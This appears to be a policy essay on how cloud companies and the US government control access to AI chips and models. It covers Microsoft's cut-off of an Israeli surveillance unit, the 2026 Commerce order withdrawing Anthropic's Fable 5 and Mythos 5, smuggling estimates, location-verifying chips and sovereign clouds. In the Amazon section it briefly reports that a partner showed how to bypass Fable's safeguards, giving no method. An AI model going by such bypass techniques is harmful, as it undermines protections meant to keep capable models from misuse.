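In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, Unit 8200, had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate.

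On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, while continuing other work for the country. Microsoft based this decision on its own terms, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the investigators had used Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Heim and colleagues expected a provider to be able to use roughly this kind of information.

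No government is known to have ordered this. The US government was supplying Israel with weapons at the time, so it is very unlikely to have wanted the unit cut off. Microsoft was under pressure from journalists, employees and some investors, but it could legally have kept serving the unit. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a cloud company making the decision itself.

The customer's loss was limited. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Because it had another supplier, it did not need to go to court. The case shows that a company can refuse a government agency for its own reasons, but that the refusal may not deprive the agency of computing for long.

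Three cases from one company are too few to establish how often cut-offs happen. These cases became public because the customers were prominent, whereas a small business's loss of its account may go unreported. Cut-offs are also more dramatic than most uses of a cloud company's influence, which probably lies mainly in less conspicuous decisions, such as where to build and whom to serve first.

### How Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models

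The US government's power over the companies themselves became much clearer in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had just released its Fable 5 model to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described it as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Ten days before the government stepped in, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for vetting advanced models.

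On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so within hours it turned the models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

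#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction, without publishing a rule. BIS had used such letters before, including for chip sales to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. In the letter, the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

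Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The section of the EAR he cited deals with such agencies in a defined set of countries, yet the order also applied to people with no connection to them, such as a French nurse. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered that mismatch odd and raised a more basic objection. The EAR controls the release of technology, but someone who uses a model over the internet sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

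Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he too doubted that using a model remotely was an export. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export law had not traditionally covered such services.

The order was hard to reconcile with BIS's position at the time that the EAR did not cover renting out computing. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was treating even a single question typed by any foreigner into an American model as something it could forbid.

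Despite these legal doubts, Anthropic complied with the order while publicly disagreeing with it. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain its actions (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). The dispute ended before a court could settle the legal question. A government can still get what it wants with a doubtful legal argument if the company has to comply before the dispute is resolved.

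#### The part Amazon played

The order's reported origin suggests that cloud companies can influence Washington's decisions as well as follow them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. That partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing.

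Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Sacks called it far more serious and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Washington issued the order, but Amazon seems to have had a good deal of influence on it. If the reports are right, Amazon noticed a problem with a product made by Anthropic, one of its cloud customers, and told the government, which then acted. This resembles the verifying role that Heim and colleagues had in mind, except that no rule defined what Amazon should report or gave Anthropic a chance to respond first. Amazon also had mixed interests, because it owns part of Anthropic and develops its own models.

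#### Getting the models back

The government restored access in stages, and for a short time Commerce Secretary Lutnick was choosing Anthropic's customers by name. In late June he sent the company a list of "certain trusted partners" that could use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Eighteen days after the letter, on June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had first made several commitments, including one to detect and deal with security problems proactively. As with chip licenses, the government attached new conditions to its permission.

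Foreign customers had no part in this. A hospital in Spain that had built a service on Fable 5 lost it on a Friday evening because of an order addressed to someone else. The hospital could not apply for the license, and Anthropic could say the law had left it no choice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to such customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." The quick reversal is some comfort. Rozenshtein noted that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American industry.

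The episode also left a more lasting arrangement, a voluntary framework for advanced models that the administration reportedly completed in August but did not publish. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic does have a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the framework's terms.

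### How far can a cloud company act as a licensor?

A de facto licensor has no legal power to license, but its decisions determine who gets a controlled resource and on what terms. Cloud companies partly fit this description when they choose among lawful customers. How much their choices matter depends on what other options a rejected customer has.

#### Other suppliers and contracts

Unit 8200 could reportedly turn to Amazon. In a country where Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have data centers with advanced chips, no single company can deny computing to a customer that the others want. They compete especially hard for foreign governments. Competition is weaker where only one of them has built data centers, and for very large orders. A university that needs 50 chips can find them almost anywhere, but a ministry that wants 5,000 in its own country may depend on a single company's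 building plans.

Competition among cloud companies does not protect customers from Washington's restrictions. The sanctions on Khan applied to Amazon and Google as much as to Microsoft, and every operator that obeys the November limit will refuse a customer above it. When all the suppliers refuse at once, they are almost certainly following a government order.

A contract can protect a customer if the company changes its mind. If the Malay-language project has reserved 4,000 chips for three years, the operator cannot give them to its product team in the second year without risking a claim for damages. But cloud contracts commonly allow the provider to suspend a service when the law requires it. Microsoft tried to reassure European governments in April 2025 by promising to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with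 them. The promise would bind the company to fight, which is worth something, but it would not keep the service running if a court let the order stand, or rule out a same-day loss of service like the one Anthropic's customers experienced.

#### The host country's own law

A data center needs land, electricity, water and permits, and the host government controls most of these. It could require the operator to reserve 20 percent of its capacity for local users as a condition of the permit. In Kuala Lumpur that would be 2,000 of the 10,000 chips, enough for the hospital network. The company would probably accept if it wanted the site badly enough, and several companies want sites in Malaysia. A country where companies aren't competing to build would get a worse deal or none.

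Host governments can also forbid companies to obey another government. The EU's blocking statute prohibits European companies from complying with the foreign sanctions it lists. A company caught between conflicting laws has to break one, and American cloud companies have more to lose in the United States. Host-country law is therefore a poor defense against orders from Washington, though it works well against a company's own choices.

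#### Chinese suppliers

A government can buy computing from a Chinese cloud company instead. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have no reason to enforce American preferences about customers, but they are short of advanced chips because the headquarters test restricts exports to companies based in China.

The possibility of buying Huawei equipment may still help a country bargain, because American officials object to that equipment in foreign data centers much more strongly than the number of chips would justify. G42 got its investment from Microsoft partly by giving up its Huawei equipment. A country can make that concession only once, and only if it has Huawei equipment to remove or a believable plan to buy some.

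#### Chips that belong to local companies

In most of Europe and in Japan, a local company can buy advanced chips without a US license if it plans to keep its rentals to Chinese customers within the limit. The claim that American cloud companies act as licensors largely fails there. An American cloud company may be cheaper or better, but the export rules don't prevent customers from choosing a local alternative.

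The claim is stronger in Malaysia or Thailand, where a local buyer needs a license and an American company does not. Until BIS approves the local buyer, the American company may be the only one with new chips to rent out. Its power comes from the licensing rule as well as its own investment, and that power would shrink if BIS granted local licenses quickly.

Owning chips also gives a ministry more time to respond if Washington turns against it. If the ministry rents its computing from an American cloud company, the company may have to end the service that day. If it owns 2,000 chips in its own building, it can keep using them for years while it negotiates or finds another supplier.

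Local ownership would not have preserved anyone's access to Fable 5, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A ministry that wants protection from that kind of order needs its own chips and a model whose weights it has already downloaded.

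## Could the same security be had with less dependence on American operators?

Other safeguards could provide some of the same security. Advance approval, regular counts and chips that report their location could make a well-run local data center nearly as safe from smuggling as an American one. These measures would do less to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips remotely, but American ownership has not prevented that either. No alternative would free another country from US control over the chips, because US export law applies to them whoever operates them. The alternatives would mainly change who chooses the customers and how quickly a customer can lose access to computing.

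### What trusted operators are supposed to prevent

Under these rules, an operator must keep the chips where the US government expects them to be and keep out users whom the rules exclude. Guards and inventories help with the first task but not the second, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia remotely.

#### Chips that disappear

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which described nearly 300,000 H100s' worth of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowered that number because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the total. The second method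 multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by the quantity each sold. The methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible and based its central guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are similar in size but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI modeled the Chinese market in much the same way. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, added its own figure for 2025 to the CNAS figure and reached a total of about 452,000 H100s.

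Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion that Epoch AI listed:

| Alleged source | Kind of business | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | American server maker | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | Singapore cloud company | 111,000 |
| Ten others | Mostly small companies and brokers | 30,000 |

In the Supermicro case, federal prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China.

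Megaspeed rents out chips in Malaysian data centers. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's authorities opened their own inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. A year later the police concluded they did not have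 enough evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed any offense. Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations seriously and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

None of the 12 entries on Epoch AI's list is a hyperscaler. This supports the view that the largest cloud companies rarely lose chips, although the list covers only known cases and leaves out any that investigators missed. The list gives less support to preferring American companies in general, because the largest alleged scheme began inside one.

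#### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Renting probably gives Chinese companies more computing than smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimated that they could use chips in other countries equivalent to about 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up ranges for known projects and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. Most of this renting appears to have been legal before November 2026.

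American cloud companies have supplied computing to Chinese companies. Patel and colleagues noted ByteDance's heavy use of American clouds, and the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's later estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese companies, but none would answer.

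Smaller operators also have Chinese customers, but how many is unclear. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot had bought servers containing GB300s and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026) noted in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

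The heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same cluster, and the customer only has to send in its data and collect the results. The delay in sending data between China and the data centers is therefore not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk did, that Chinese companies could use these chips for large-scale training.

Moonshot seems to value the access highly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The November rule does not cut off all of that computing, since a data center can still rent up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without a license.

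The hyperscalers therefore have a better record than smaller operators at keeping chips in place, but there is no good evidence that they were better at keeping Chinese developers out. Until November, they generally had no legal duty to keep them out.

### Five alternatives

Under all five alternatives, BIS could still require a license for the original shipment, for a later transfer and for some new uses of the chips. It could also stop future deliveries and put an operator on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule would apply to a chip made in Taiwan whether a Malaysian ministry or Microsoft owned it.

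| Alternative | Diversion risk | Host control | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEU status for local operators | Low if officials inspect, higher if they rely on paperwork | Local owner chooses customers within US conditions | High for a small operator | Rules written in 2024, but BIS may have abolished them |
| Chips that report their location | Lower for smuggling, little change for renting | Depends on who owns the chips | Low for newer chips | Nvidia has a tool, and Congress is considering a requirement |
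| Sovereign cloud | Depends on the local partner's checks | Local staff and customer-held keys | High | In use in Europe |
| Approval shared among allies | As high as the least careful member allows | More for allies, perhaps none for the host | Low for operators, high for governments | Would need a new agreement |
| Duties on American operators | About the same as now | Customers gain rights, but ownership stays American | Low to moderate | Hosts could begin with permits and contracts |

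### VEU status for local operators

BIS proposed this solution in 2024. After a single review, a locally owned company could import chips about as freely as an American company now can in Malaysia. It could choose which lawful customers to serve. If the local government wanted 20 percent of the chips to go to universities, it would be dealing with a company subject to its own law.

The Megaspeed case is the obvious argument against relying less on American operators. The company was in a friendly country and had real data centers and billions of dollars to spend, so it might have written a good application. With approval, it would have received chips even faster.

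But the half-yearly reports under the VEU rules might have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's within months. If reexporters had reported 136,000 chips delivered and the operator had reported 86,000 in the building, officials would have known to ask about the difference. An inspection before approval might also have stopped the front company in the Supermicro case. According to the indictment, the company had far too little capacity to store or use the servers it was buying.

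A dishonest operator can file a false inventory, so inspectors need to check the reports. Even an inspection may not be enough. One broker on Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI still counts 2,400 chips from him as diverted.

These checks burden honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of the American server seller International Computer Concepts, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that the November rule had put customers in Malaysia through a new layer of compliance after they had already passed screening. One lasting approval could save such customers from repeating the process for every order.

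The US government would keep its power to set conditions, refuse applicants and remove operators. For the program to reduce dependence on American companies, BIS would have to approve some local ones, and it is not publicly known to have approved any.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can help to show where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The greatest possible distance along the cable is therefore:

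distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply comes back in 1 millisecond, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make a chip in China seem to be in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to do something harder, such as extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine in Malaysia.

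Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relayed an estimate from CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart or, in some cases, to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

#### The Chip Security Act

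The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this general kind on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed inspections and company statements as alternatives to signals in the draft. The Commerce Department would decide which methods to require.

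The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

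Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account easier to believe. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free location-checking software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines server data with signal delays. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. The signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so operators would have to account for H100s, an older type, another way.

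Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It refers to "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which could give an operator time to hide a problem. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound, and nuclear inspectors also rely on surprise. The department could address both weaknesses without a new law by choosing signals or unannounced visits and by acting before the deadline.

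The bill's prospects improved on December 3, when Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress still has to pass the package. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

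#### What a location cannot show

Location checks cannot identify the customer. If Moonshot rented GB300s in Thailand, location checks would have correctly placed every chip in Thailand. Someone would still have had to find out who was renting them, which is no easier for an American operator in Bangkok than for a well-run Thai one.

The checks could nevertheless weaken the security case for American ownership. If officials can verify that a Malaysian company's chips are still in Malaysia, they have less reason to require that Microsoft own the chips.

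They could also make other countries more dependent on Nvidia. The company runs the software and decides who must use it, and its new requirement covers only foreign neoclouds. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relayed a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds for their customers' names and needs before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data center runs late. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The November rule has no such test. A Malaysian operator could therefore meet BIS's requirements and still get no chips because it failed to meet Nvidia's.

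Congress could reduce this problem by letting operators choose among several approved checking services. A host government could also insist on receiving the same location data that BIS receives, which would at least let it investigate missing chips itself.

### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to limit control by foreign companies or governments. European governments and cloud companies have done much to develop the idea. In France, Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud services, and S3NS, a Thales company, offers Google's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud uses staff in the European Union, but Amazon owns it.

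The designs differ in who holds the encryption keys, who works in the data center and who owns the machines. These choices protect against different risks.

With *customer-held keys*, a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the key on its own premises, so the operator can store the files but cannot read them. To train a model, the ministry has to release the key for that job, because chips ordinarily need unencrypted data. Some newer chips decrypt the data only inside a protected part of the hardware, which keeps it hidden from the operator's staff. The ministry can therefore keep its data secret, but it cannot stop the operator from turning off the machines.

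*Local staff* give better protection against a sudden loss of service. Suppose a Malaysian company's employees run an American company's software in Kuala Lumpur. If Washington orders the American company to cut off a customer, those employees may be able to keep the service going, provided the software works without a connection to the United States. The American company could still withhold updates and repairs. The service would then become less secure and less reliable over the following months, but the customer would have some time to find a replacement.

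Local ownership of the machines would make the arrangement even more independent, but in Malaysia it would also bring back the license requirement. A local partner that bought its own chips to run Google's software for Malaysian customers would probably not qualify for the American exclusion.

For Washington, the danger is that local staff might accept a forbidden customer and encryption would hide what the customer was doing. The ministry could keep its encryption keys and still allow supervision, because an auditor could examine the kind of usage records that Heim and colleagues described, which do not reveal the customer's data.

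Cost is probably the main obstacle for a smaller country. A sovereign cloud needs its own staff and equipment, and if it accepts only domestic customers, it cannot rent chips that are idle at night to users in other time zones. A large European country can spread these costs over many public bodies. A country with one ministry that wants 2,000 chips might do better to buy them.

### Approval shared among allied governments

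Allied governments could agree on one set of security standards and recognize each other's approvals. If the Dutch government certified Nebius, BIS would let the company send chips to Singapore on the same terms it gives CoreWeave. The Netherlands would check Nebius's compliance at its headquarters, and Singapore would inspect the data center.

Parts of this idea already have support. Heim and colleagues wanted many countries to adopt common checks on large cloud customers. The AI Diffusion Rule opened universal VEU status to companies from 18 partner countries, although BIS alone would have approved them. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that studies illicit networks, found that China had obtained restricted chips by exploiting gaps in coordination and enforcement between jurisdictions, a weakness that better coordination would address.

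A shared system could be only as strict as its least careful member. If one government approved a bad operator to win an investment, chips could go missing in another country. Governments can also reach different conclusions about the same company. The Singapore police closed one part of the Megaspeed case for lack of evidence while the American investigation continued. That decision may have been right under Singapore's law, but a joint approval system would need a way to decide whether such a company could keep buying chips.

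The members could limit the risk by starting with a small group, sharing inspection results and letting any government suspend an operator for a few weeks while the others reviewed the evidence. They would also have to agree on voting rules. If every member had a veto, an operator would need more approvals than it does now. If a majority could approve an operator over American objections, Washington would probably refuse to join. A more realistic compromise would be for each member to recognize the others' approvals but keep the right to suspend them.

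The United States does not seem to be moving in this direction. The MATCH Act, another bill in the defense package, would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. These countries would be following a decision already made in Washington, but they have some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make equipment that advanced chip factories need.

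If the United States shared approval with the Netherlands or Japan, Malaysia would mainly gain a wider choice of suppliers, because European and Japanese cloud companies could build there as easily as American ones. A Malaysian operator would need permission from a group of foreign governments instead of one, unless Malaysia joined the group or the members accepted Malaysia's own inspections.

### Duties for American operators

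The other four options would bring in different operators or watch operators more closely. A host country could instead accept American operators and limit how they use their power over customers. Railways and telephone companies have long had a similar duty to serve the public on reasonable terms.

For a cloud company, the duties could include:

- **Equal treatment.** It would publish its prices and its rules for sharing scarce chips, and apply them to every lawful customer.
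- **Notice.** It would give reasons and a period of warning before ending a service.
- **Appeal.** An independent person could review the decision quickly and order the company to restore the service where the law allowed.

Some protections against suspension already exist. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend customers over illegal or prohibited content. Microsoft has voluntarily promised European governments that it would fight suspension orders in court. A host government could write stronger duties into a data center's permit, or a ministry could put them in its contract.

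Security officials would have good reason to object to requiring advance notice in every case, because a customer training a model for a foreign military could finish the job or copy its files during the 30-day warning period. The company could therefore suspend a customer immediately if the law required it or if the company had evidence of serious harm, and explain the decision to the reviewer within a few days. It would still have to give the full 30 days' notice if it had only changed its own terms.

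In the cases involving Microsoft, such a system would have helped some customers more than others. Nayara Energy could have asked a reviewer whether European sanctions required Microsoft to cut off service in India. The prosecutor in The Hague would have gained little, because a reviewer could not authorize Microsoft to break American sanctions law.

The reviewer could also help lawful customers rejected by an overly cautious operator, such as a Singaporean start-up with a minority Chinese investor. Even after a ruling for the start-up, the operator might still refuse it for fear of punishment from BIS, so BIS would have to promise not to penalize operators that had checked a customer properly and made an honest mistake. The US government would give up very little control by making this promise, since it could still tell operators to drop a customer after learning something new.

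Equal treatment is harder to enforce than a requirement to give notice. An American company in Kuala Lumpur could tell every customer that no chips were available and use them all for its own products. The host government would need access to the company's records to discover this. A permit that reserved a fixed number of chips for local users would be easier to check.

### Replacing nationality with a test of conduct

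BIS could combine several of these measures by changing who qualifies for the exclusion in its November rule. Any operator without a parent in a D:5 country or Macau could receive chips without individual licenses if it accepted location checks, checks on its customers, inventory reports and surprise inspections. American companies would have to meet the same conditions.

A dishonest operator could still sign up, so BIS could release the chips in batches and require proof that the earlier ones were still in place. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had arrived 10,000 at a time, with a reliable count of every chip before each new shipment, deliveries would have stopped before much more than 10,000 went missing, compared with the 50,000 that were actually unaccounted for.

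The counts would delay large orders. An order of 136,000 chips would need 14 batches, with 13 counts between them. If each count delayed the next shipment by two weeks, the last batch would arrive six months late. Newer chips that report their location could shorten the delay, and BIS could allow larger batches once an operator had a good record. A small company ordering 5,000 chips would get them in one batch.

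This would put a Malaysian operator on the same legal footing as an American one in Malaysia, though the Malaysian operator would still pay more per chip to comply. BIS would also need enough inspectors to visit data centers in all five countries. The present exclusion is much easier to administer, because an exporter can check where a company has its headquarters without visiting a site.
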